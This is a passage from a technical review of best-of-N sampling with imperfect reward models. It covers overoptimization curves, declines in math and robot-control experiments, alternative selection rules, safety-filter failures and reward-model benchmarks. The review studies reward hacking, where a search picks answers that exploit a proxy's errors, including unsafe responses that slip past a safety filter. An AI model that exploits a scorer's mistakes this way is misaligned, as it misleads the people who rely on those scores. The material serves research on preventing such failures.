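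Such errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the paper, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, while the scores of all the others contain a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Most of the highest scores then belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of accepted answers from 0.74 to 0.34. With still stricter thresholds, it slowly climbs back and levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the better of the mediocre answers need less luck to pass, so they dominate in the end.)

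### Systematic errors on unusual answers

The chosen answer can become worse than a typical one only if, over some range of high scores, the reward model gives higher scores to worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selection can then favor answers far longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

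This is the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A large N makes this failure more likely because the samples include more atypical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the reward model's failures on such answers to spurious correlations and poor coverage in its training data. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

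One formula covers all these cases. Rank the generator's possible answers by proxy score, and let q(u) be the average true quality of those at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

This is a weighted average of q, and the highest-scoring answers get more of the weight as N grows. The top 5% of answers by score get 5% of the weight when N = 1, 40% when N = 10 and 92% when N = 50. If q keeps rising up to the highest score, more candidates always help. If q is flat among the highest scores, the gain levels off. If q falls there, a large enough N makes the chosen answer worse.

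Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated the decline with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the proxy score equal to the true score for most answers, but reversed the relationship among the highest-scored answers, so that a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. As the number of samples increased, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

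They also present a theorem that the true score has at most one turning point as N grows, so it could only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. But the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th and 1 above that. Expected quality is then 0.49 for one candidate, 0.90 for ten, 0.10 for a thousand and almost exactly 1 for a hundred thousand. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. Without that condition, a decline at one budget does not rule out a recovery at a larger one.

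### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the true quality. This model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions.

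Gao and colleagues used a generator with 1.2 billion parameters to write pairs of answers, and labeled the better answer in each pair using a gold model's scores. They trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the chosen answers.

They measured the strength of selection by its *KL divergence*, which expresses how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual output. Best-of-N returns answers at percentile u $N u^{N-1}$ times as often as a single draw does. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers gives, if there are no ties,

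$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. It depends only on N, so it is the same for a good reward model and a useless one.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with gold scores shifted so that the generator's average is 0, the results closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

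Here α is the initial slope and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.5, the gain is between 0.65 and 0.67 times d for every N from 10 to 10,000. Independent normal noise therefore produces almost a straight line, with a lower α than a perfect scorer and a β close to zero. Gao and colleagues interpret their results similarly, linking noise to α and attributing β mainly to extremal errors.

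The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad\text{where}\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

Past this point, the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called *overoptimization*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 candidates. It is 0.83 with 10 candidates, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Because N grows exponentially with d², a modest improvement in the reward model can allow a much larger search. For example, lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 candidates.

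Many formulas can fit a curve that has already been measured, so the best evidence for this one is that it predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose it using results up to N = 1,000. When they extended the search to N = 60,000, the gold scores were close to the predicted ones.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size to make the peak score predictable. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

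A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two generators.

Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also made the gold score rise and then fall. It took far more KL divergence than sampling did to reach a given point on the curve, and the curve followed a different formula. We therefore can't infer how much KL divergence is safe with one method from how much is safe with another.

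### What a gold model can show about human judgement

A gold model can score millions of answers consistently, which makes the small average changes at large N measurable. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons can lead a search away from what the source of those comparisons prefers, even when the labels contain no random mistakes.

Human ratings might not show the same decline, because the gold model imitates human preferences imperfectly and may also be unreliable on unusual answers. It might give high scores to answers with flaws that people would notice, or low scores to answers that people would like. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models can share errors. Their proxy and gold models had the same architecture, so both may fail to penalize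 some of the same faults.

In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, the winner was a description of a tornado, and the gold score dropped to −0.34 while the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. With 30,000 candidates, the winner was a description of a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although most people would say that the sponge is the answer. Results for a single question can be this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

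Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design with a different gold model, AlpacaRM, trained on human preference data. The generator produced 12,600 answers to each prompt, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. The researchers trained some proxies on data with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among people. In some runs, the gold score again rose and then fell. So the effect does not depend on OpenAI's gold model, but this experiment still used a model to judge quality.

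### Declines on problems with known answers

Mathematics problems avoid this weakness because the correct answer is known. Cobbe and colleagues found that the share of problems solved fell beyond 400 candidates. One likely reason is that their verifier had learned from only 100 solutions per problem. A kind of wrong solution that appears once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of being missing from those 100 solutions, but it will probably turn up in a search over several thousand.

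Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe when this should happen. In their simplest model, the scores of correct answers follow one normal distribution and the scores of wrong answers another. With two candidates, what matters is which kind of answer has the higher average score. With very many candidates, the kind whose scores vary more supplies the winner. Accuracy therefore rises and later falls towards zero if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest correct and wrong scores draw level at roughly

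$$n^\star=e^{(g/h)^2/2},$$

where g is the gap between the two means and h is the gap between the two standard deviations. This is only a rough guide to the turning point, partly because it ignores how often the generator is right. If the means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, n* is e²⁰⁰, far more answers than anyone could ever sample.

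Yano and colleagues then scored the stored answers from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models that ranked near the top of a recent leaderboard. The data contained 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. According to the model, accuracy should eventually fall in all these cases as more answers are sampled.

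Overall accuracy was nevertheless still rising at the largest budget. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% in the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking. They selected these cases for their declines, so the sample doesn't indicate how common such declines are, but a rising average can clearly hide severe losses on particular problems. The figures for 8,192 candidates are also less certain than those for small numbers of candidates, because draws that large from a pool of 10,000 answers mostly contain the same top-scoring ones.

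### A recent test in robot control

The same selection problem arises outside text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used 60 simulated tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without breaking safety rules. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

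The researchers introduced errors only into the verifier's simulation. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by random amounts, typically around 10 cm in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Because the researchers could also score every chosen movement without these errors, they needed no learned gold model.

On average, verifier errors removed much of the benefit of search but did not make it harmful. Over all tasks and all three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate verifier. Rule violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the accurate one. With noisy object positions, safe completion was 44.5% with 75 candidates, hardly better than with one.

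Some tasks did show large declines. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, when the arm in the verifier's simulation responded too strongly, the safe completion rate fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. It still fell, from 77% to 64%, with 18 runs per task instead of 10. On a soda-can handover task with noisy object positions, the rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, but each rate came from only ten runs, so the drop was from five successes to one.

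Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the declines probably look larger and more typical than they are. In the tasks with simulated hands, the verifier's predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so that decline is not a clear case of true quality falling while the proxy score rises. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy object positions fits the definition better. Between 30 and 75 candidates, the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 of 50 runs.

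A further analysis compared different values of N on the same saved decisions. At each decision, it chose the movement with the best progress score among those the verifier predicted to be safe. The chosen movement broke a safety rule at 95 decisions with the first 5 candidates and at 161 with all 75. Part of the increase may be because the count with 75 candidates included harder decisions. With 5 candidates, the researchers left out 268 decisions because the verifier predicted no movement to be safe, but with 75 they left out none.

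## Can a different selection rule prevent the decline?

When best-of-N gets worse with more candidates, one can keep the reward model but change the selection rule so that a single extreme score no longer decides which answer is chosen. Several such rules prevent most of the decline at large N, but they seldom do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Spreading the choice over several high scores

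*Soft best-of-N*, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, draws one of the N candidates at random but favors high scores. It returns candidate i, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j/T}}.$$

The temperature T sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. At a temperature of 0.2, the rule picks the top candidate 83% of the time and the runner-up 11%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the top candidate 37% of the time and the runner-up 25%. The rule approaches best-of-N as T approaches zero, and a random choice as T grows.

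Unlike ordinary best-of-N, soft best-of-N with a fixed temperature $T$ approaches a fixed distribution as N grows. In that distribution, each answer's probability is its usual probability multiplied by $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescaled. The KL divergence between the output distribution and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Finding the right strength of selection

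Someone still has to choose the temperature, or N itself. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune, which looks for the setting at which stronger selection stops improving true quality. For best-of-N, this means setting the derivative of the expected quality with respect to N to zero. With q(u) again standing for the average true quality at score percentile u, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0.$$

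A slightly larger N moves probability from answers below score percentile $e^{-1/N}$ (about the 90th for N = 10) to answers above it. At the best N, this shift leaves average quality unchanged. At the best setting for soft best-of-N, quality and score percentile are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns. If quality changes direction more than once, several settings can meet either condition, so a setting that meets it may not be the best one.

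In an invented case, an answer's quality equals its score percentile up to the 95th, then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. A random answer has an average quality of 0.475. Best-of-N peaks at 0.72 with six candidates and drops to 0.19 with 100. Soft best-of-N, applied to the percentiles at a temperature of 0.14, prevents this drop and levels off at 0.70 however large the pool, slightly below the best-of-N peak.

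HedgeTune needs at least a rough estimate of q(u), which requires true quality scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores once, from a stronger but more expensive judge. In their synthetic test, where the top 5% of scores were misleading, the tuned temperature gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N from around 50 candidates onwards. With trained reward models, tuned soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-N curve and stayed there. Where true quality fell as the reward model's score rose, across the whole range of scores, the best setting was to ignore the scores.

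The gains were modest in the robot experiments, where Khattar and colleagues tried four levels of softness with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best level raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and with noisy object positions it rose from 44.5% to 45.8%. A robot that took the first proposed movement reached 43.8%. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a gain of four points is about one and a half standard errors, and choosing the best of four levels after seeing the results overstates the gain. The best level also differed between kinds of error.

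### What is the most that any rule can achieve?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close a search can come to some better source of answers, the target, when the reward model is imperfect. Their result depends on how much probability the generator already gives to the target's answers. They call this coverage too, but it is a different quantity from the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. It does not depend on N, and they measure it by a coefficient C that is *lower* when coverage is better:

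$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator writes answer y, and π*(y) is the probability that the target does. C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers drawn from the target. If the generator is right with probability p, and the target gives only the generator's correct answers in the same proportions as the generator, C is 1/p.

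Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary answers. The expected quality that a search must be prepared to lose, compared with the target, is then of the order of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

For any selection rule and any number of samples, if C is at least 16, there are cases with this ε and a coefficient no larger than C in which the rule loses at least a quarter of this amount. Huang and colleagues also give a rule that never loses more than a constant multiple of this amount.

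An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers have a quality of 1.0 and the rest 0.9, but the reward model scores them all 0.9. Its root-mean-square error, ε, is only 0.01. For a target that gives only the best answers, C is 100, so ε√C is 0.1. A rule that has only these scores cannot distinguish the best answers from the rest, so it loses almost exactly 0.1.

Best-of-N can fall short of this standard. Huang and colleagues bound its loss by the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as good answers enter the pool, and the other grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ as the search finds the reward model's mistakes. Even with the best N, the bound shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of only 100. In some cases, best-of-N can do no better than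 this.

Their own rule applies *pessimism*, a principle from reinforcement learning that treats poorly supported high estimates with suspicion. It multiplies each answer's usual probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where β sets the degree of caution and the procedure adjusts the cutoff λ so that the average multiplier is 1. For the four candidates above and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4. The top candidate gets a probability of 75%, the runner-up 25% and the others nothing. In practice the procedure uses a first pass over the samples to estimate the cutoff, and then accepts or rejects answers at random in proportion to their multipliers.

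Because the multiplier rises linearly rather than exponentially, it limits how much the search can favor a rare answer. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, no answer becomes more than six times as likely as before, whereas soft best-of-N at a temperature of 0.2 can make an answer up to nearly 148 times as likely. The guarantee for pessimism therefore does not weaken as N grows. Actual quality can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β also depends on ε and C, which the user usually doesn't know.

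Huang and colleagues compared the two rules with up to 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, in relative terms, while pessimism was about as accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons across three benchmarks, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for pessimism but did not tune N for best-of-N.

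### Why best-of-N looks better when judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. Block is an author of both papers. They judge a rule by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is better than an ordinary answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. This measure fits best-of-N more closely than squared error does, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks.

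Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule can guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor. Switching from expected quality to win rate matters because win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1,000 points and the others are worth between 0 and 1. A search that misses the rare answer and returns the best of the rest loses at least 999 points of quality, but less than 0.1 percentage points of win rate. The cases where best-of-N does badly on expected quality depend on rare, valuable answers like this one.

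Which verdict applies depends on how the model is used. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users only say which of two replies they prefer, but it suits a medical or safety application less well because it counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two objectives coincide, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

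Too large an N still does harm when performance is measured by win rate, because the first part of Sriraman and Block's bound grows in proportion to N. Their remedy is to choose at random among the best-scoring 1/M of the candidates. With M = 20 and 1,000 candidates, the rule picks one of the top 50. Extra candidates locate the top 5% more precisely but do not make the selection more extreme. They prove that the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can do worse than theirs on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. M still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

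On the invented quality curve from earlier, the rules compare as follows, with a very large pool for every rule except best-of-N:

| Rule | Setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 6 (best) | 0.72 |
| Best-of-N | N = 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Soft best-of-N | T = 0.14 (best) | 0.70 |
| Pessimism | β = 0.07 (best) | 0.75 |
| Random choice from the top scores | top 22% (best) | 0.78 |

A different curve would give a different order. Finding the best settings also required knowing the true quality.

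In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adapt the selection rule to each prompt instead of using a fixed setting. Their method estimates how the proxy scores are distributed near the maximum, then adjusts the weights between exponential ones, like those of soft best-of-N, and the linear ones of pessimism. They report gains over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the distribution alone isn't enough to determine whether the high scores are accurate.

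### Marking down unusual answers

The rules so far treat two answers with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the score of answers that look unusual, on the grounds that the reward model is least reliable there. The method trains a small second network on ordinary answers from the generator, to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of answer and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. The search then returns the candidate with the highest value of

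$$\text{score}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}.$$

The training needs no labels of right and wrong. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the second network trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. This table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
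| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and beat the reward model's best result on its own by about three points. However, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer did nearly as well there, and did better than caution on the other two benchmarks. Much of the benefit therefore came from favoring typical answers, and much less of it from using the reward model's judgement more carefully.

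Formatting may explain part of this. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution that ignored the required answer format fell from first place to 996th of 1,000. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. The MATH-500 accuracies are also oddly low, given that Bay and Yearick's majority vote was right about 45% of the time on 500 MATH problems with a smaller model of the same family. The scoring may have counted many sound solutions as wrong because of their format.

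Accuracy depended on what the second network learned to predict. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger second network did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it could also predict the representation of unusual answers. Familiarity is only a rough guide to quality, because a mistake that the generator often makes will look familiar, while an unusually good solution may not.

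### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems use two learned models: a safety filter rejects some candidates, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that when the filter lets a few unsafe answers through, the reward model may mistakenly rank one of them first. In their simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors varied five times as much on the unsafe answers as on the safe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

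A more realistic test used 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier judged which of the returned responses were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

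Wachi and colleagues traced the difference to how the reward models ranked the responses. With 256 candidates, about 1.6% of searches with either reward model returned an unsafe response because no safe one had passed the filter. An unsafe response outscored every safe one in 11.7% of searches with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The filter's error rate therefore cannot be used to predict the safety of the whole system. These percentages depend on the classifier that labeled the responses, which also makes mistakes.

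They also tried pessimistic selection among the responses that passed the filter. This kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice from these responses, which helped with Beaver. With Skywork, it raised the unsafe share from 6.8% to 8.7% because it made less use of a reward model that ranked safe responses higher.

### What a selection rule cannot supply

No selection rule can recognize the unsafe responses that the filter has wrongly accepted. The robot experiments had the same problem. Khattar and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the verifier's predictions can screen out an unsafe movement that the verifier predicts is safe.

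Besides the scores, HedgeTune uses true quality ratings, and caution uses a sample of typical answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly combines several scorers using weights fitted on prompts whose true rewards are known. Khattar and colleagues used this idea to reweight the robot verifier's safety and progress scores. On the hardest tasks with simulated human hands, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, soft selection with the original weights completed 34 of 50 runs safely, and the calibrated weights raised this to 43. Across 57 tasks with the same error, the calibrated weights made little difference, and when the arm responded too weakly, they made results worse. A correction learned on a few tasks may not work on others.

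The most cautious selection rule ignores the scores and returns an ordinary answer from the generator, so cautious rules can stop a large search from doing worse than no search. To get a better answer than the scores can identify, the search needs a more accurate scorer or other evidence about the candidates.

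## How much does a better reward model gain, and which measure of accuracy predicts it?

The most direct way to improve a reward model is to train it on more comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the quality a search could reach, but they gave no formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a search that may use a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

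$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so stronger selection cannot raise it when there is little data, and more data cannot raise it when selection is weak.

### Where the square root and the logarithm come from

The model assumes a large stock of possible responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock relevant. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the qualities or the future prompts, and the generator picks relevant responses without regard to quality. No selection rule can then gain more than

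$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL half, it uses a standard inequality that limits how far an average can move when a distribution changes by a given KL divergence. Applied to a normally distributed quality, the inequality gives, for every t > 0,

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence.

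For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so its expected quality stays at μ. At best, the search returns the best relevant response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1+2pM)) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the bound. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair to find their full ranking, and returns the best relevant one. Because log √M is half of log M, the method achieves at least about 71% of the upper bound when M and K are large. Random mistakes in the labels do not change the form of the law.

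Once data is the limit, squaring M doubles its logarithm and multiplies the gain by √2, or about 1.4. Ignoring p, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the gain by about 40%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by about 10%.

The bound also suggests how large a search the data can support. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the two limits meet when N is roughly proportional to pM. The theorem does not imply that quality falls beyond this point. In the proof, the proxy score is the expected quality given all the comparisons, so selecting on it cannot lower quality on average, but a trained reward model does not have this guarantee.

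### A test with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

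A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were error-free, and about 95% to 96% when random errors flipped about a third of the labels. Soft selection gave almost the same fits as best-of-N.

Returns clearly diminish, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M 99.0%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. The first two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √log M had a clearer advantage. The fitted curve has a free constant a, so a good fit is stronger evidence for the curve's shape than for the factor of 1.4.

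The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, whereas a reward model learns features that apply to new answers. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so the theory fits the experiment only if its "responses" stand for kinds of answer that recur across prompts, with p as a rough measure of how often they recur. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so it cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

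### Do benchmark scores predict the gain from search?

People choosing among existing reward models usually rely on benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict results in search. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones.

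They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, on seven other test sets. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average search results at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

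This is good evidence that benchmarks can separate strong reward models from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that they can help choose between models with similar scores, because the 113 models covered a wide range of scores and included many variants that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. The evidence is also limited to searches over 16 candidates, where the winner comes from the top 1% of answers by score only 15% of the time.

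The same scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. In 17 training runs, reward models with middling and high scores produced about equally good language models, as long as the reward models shared a base model and training prompts with the model being trained. Reward models built on a different base often produced much worse language models, even when they had top benchmark scores.

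Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, also tested which measures predict the results of training. They used nine reward models to choose preferred answers from sets of 16, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's preferences, and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models. Of the measures they tried, *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model prefers the same answer as a person, predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, possibly because the model being trained learns to exploit any weakness in the reward model. Scores on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes.

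With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also singled out pairwise accuracy after comparing many measures, which tends to exaggerate how well the best one predicts. The study supports pairwise accuracy as a sensible first check, but we can't use it to estimate how much a few extra points of accuracy would help.

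### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, so it can miss the errors that matter most in a large search. Suppose half of a generator's answers are wrong, including all of the 1% that the reward model scores highest. Those top-scoring answers appear in only 2% of the pairs that match a right answer with a wrong one, so they lower pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But the search picks one of them 47% of the time with 64 candidates and 95% of the time with 300.

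*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures quality at the top of the ranking directly. Its *tail excess* is the average quality of the highest-scored answers to a question minus the average quality of all answers to it. If this is negative, the highest-scored answers are worse on average than a randomly chosen one. How far up the ranking to look depends on the number of candidates, N, because an extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. How much it helps depends mainly on how quality changes around the top 1/N of the ranking, which is the top 3% with 32 candidates and the top 0.1% with 1,000.

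They applied the measure to the answers that Frick and colleagues collected, with 32 answers per question, 13 learned reward models and five tasks. Tail excess among the top four answers was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them on the programming set MBPP+. With the InternLM2-7B reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 17 points less accurate than taking one at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell 6 points by 32.

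Gui and colleagues then measured tail excess on half of the questions for each combination. Where tail excess was negative, they chose a limit on N and tested that limit on the other half. In these six combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9 points over using all 32 candidates. Soft best-of-N did equally well.

Pairwise accuracy, measured on the same task, predicted nearly as well as tail excess whether a limit on N would help. Given one case where a limit clearly helped and one where it did not, tail excess identified the right one 98.3% of the time and pairwise accuracy 97.2%, a difference within the margin of error. This may be because some of the failing reward models were poor at judging code in general. In the original measurements by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B preferred the correct program in only 44% of pairs, although its average over the five tasks was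 60%. In this comparison, averaging accuracy over tasks hid more of the problem than averaging it over the whole ranking, as pairwise accuracy does.

The two measures can still give conflicting results. Gui and colleagues had a reward model score 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem with the problem removed from its input. It still ranked 58% of pairs correctly, but its top 1% of answers were right less often than average. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by 6 points at 256. When the researchers put a placeholder where the problem belonged, most of the decline disappeared, so the changed input format was probably part of the cause. In simulations where the scorer's errors varied most for poor answers, best-of-N results declined even when the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

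A pool of 32 answers is too small to measure the top 0.1%, so these results don't show that failures are rare in larger searches. Yano and colleagues found severe losses on some problems when they used thousands of candidates.

### Why accuracy must be measured within a question

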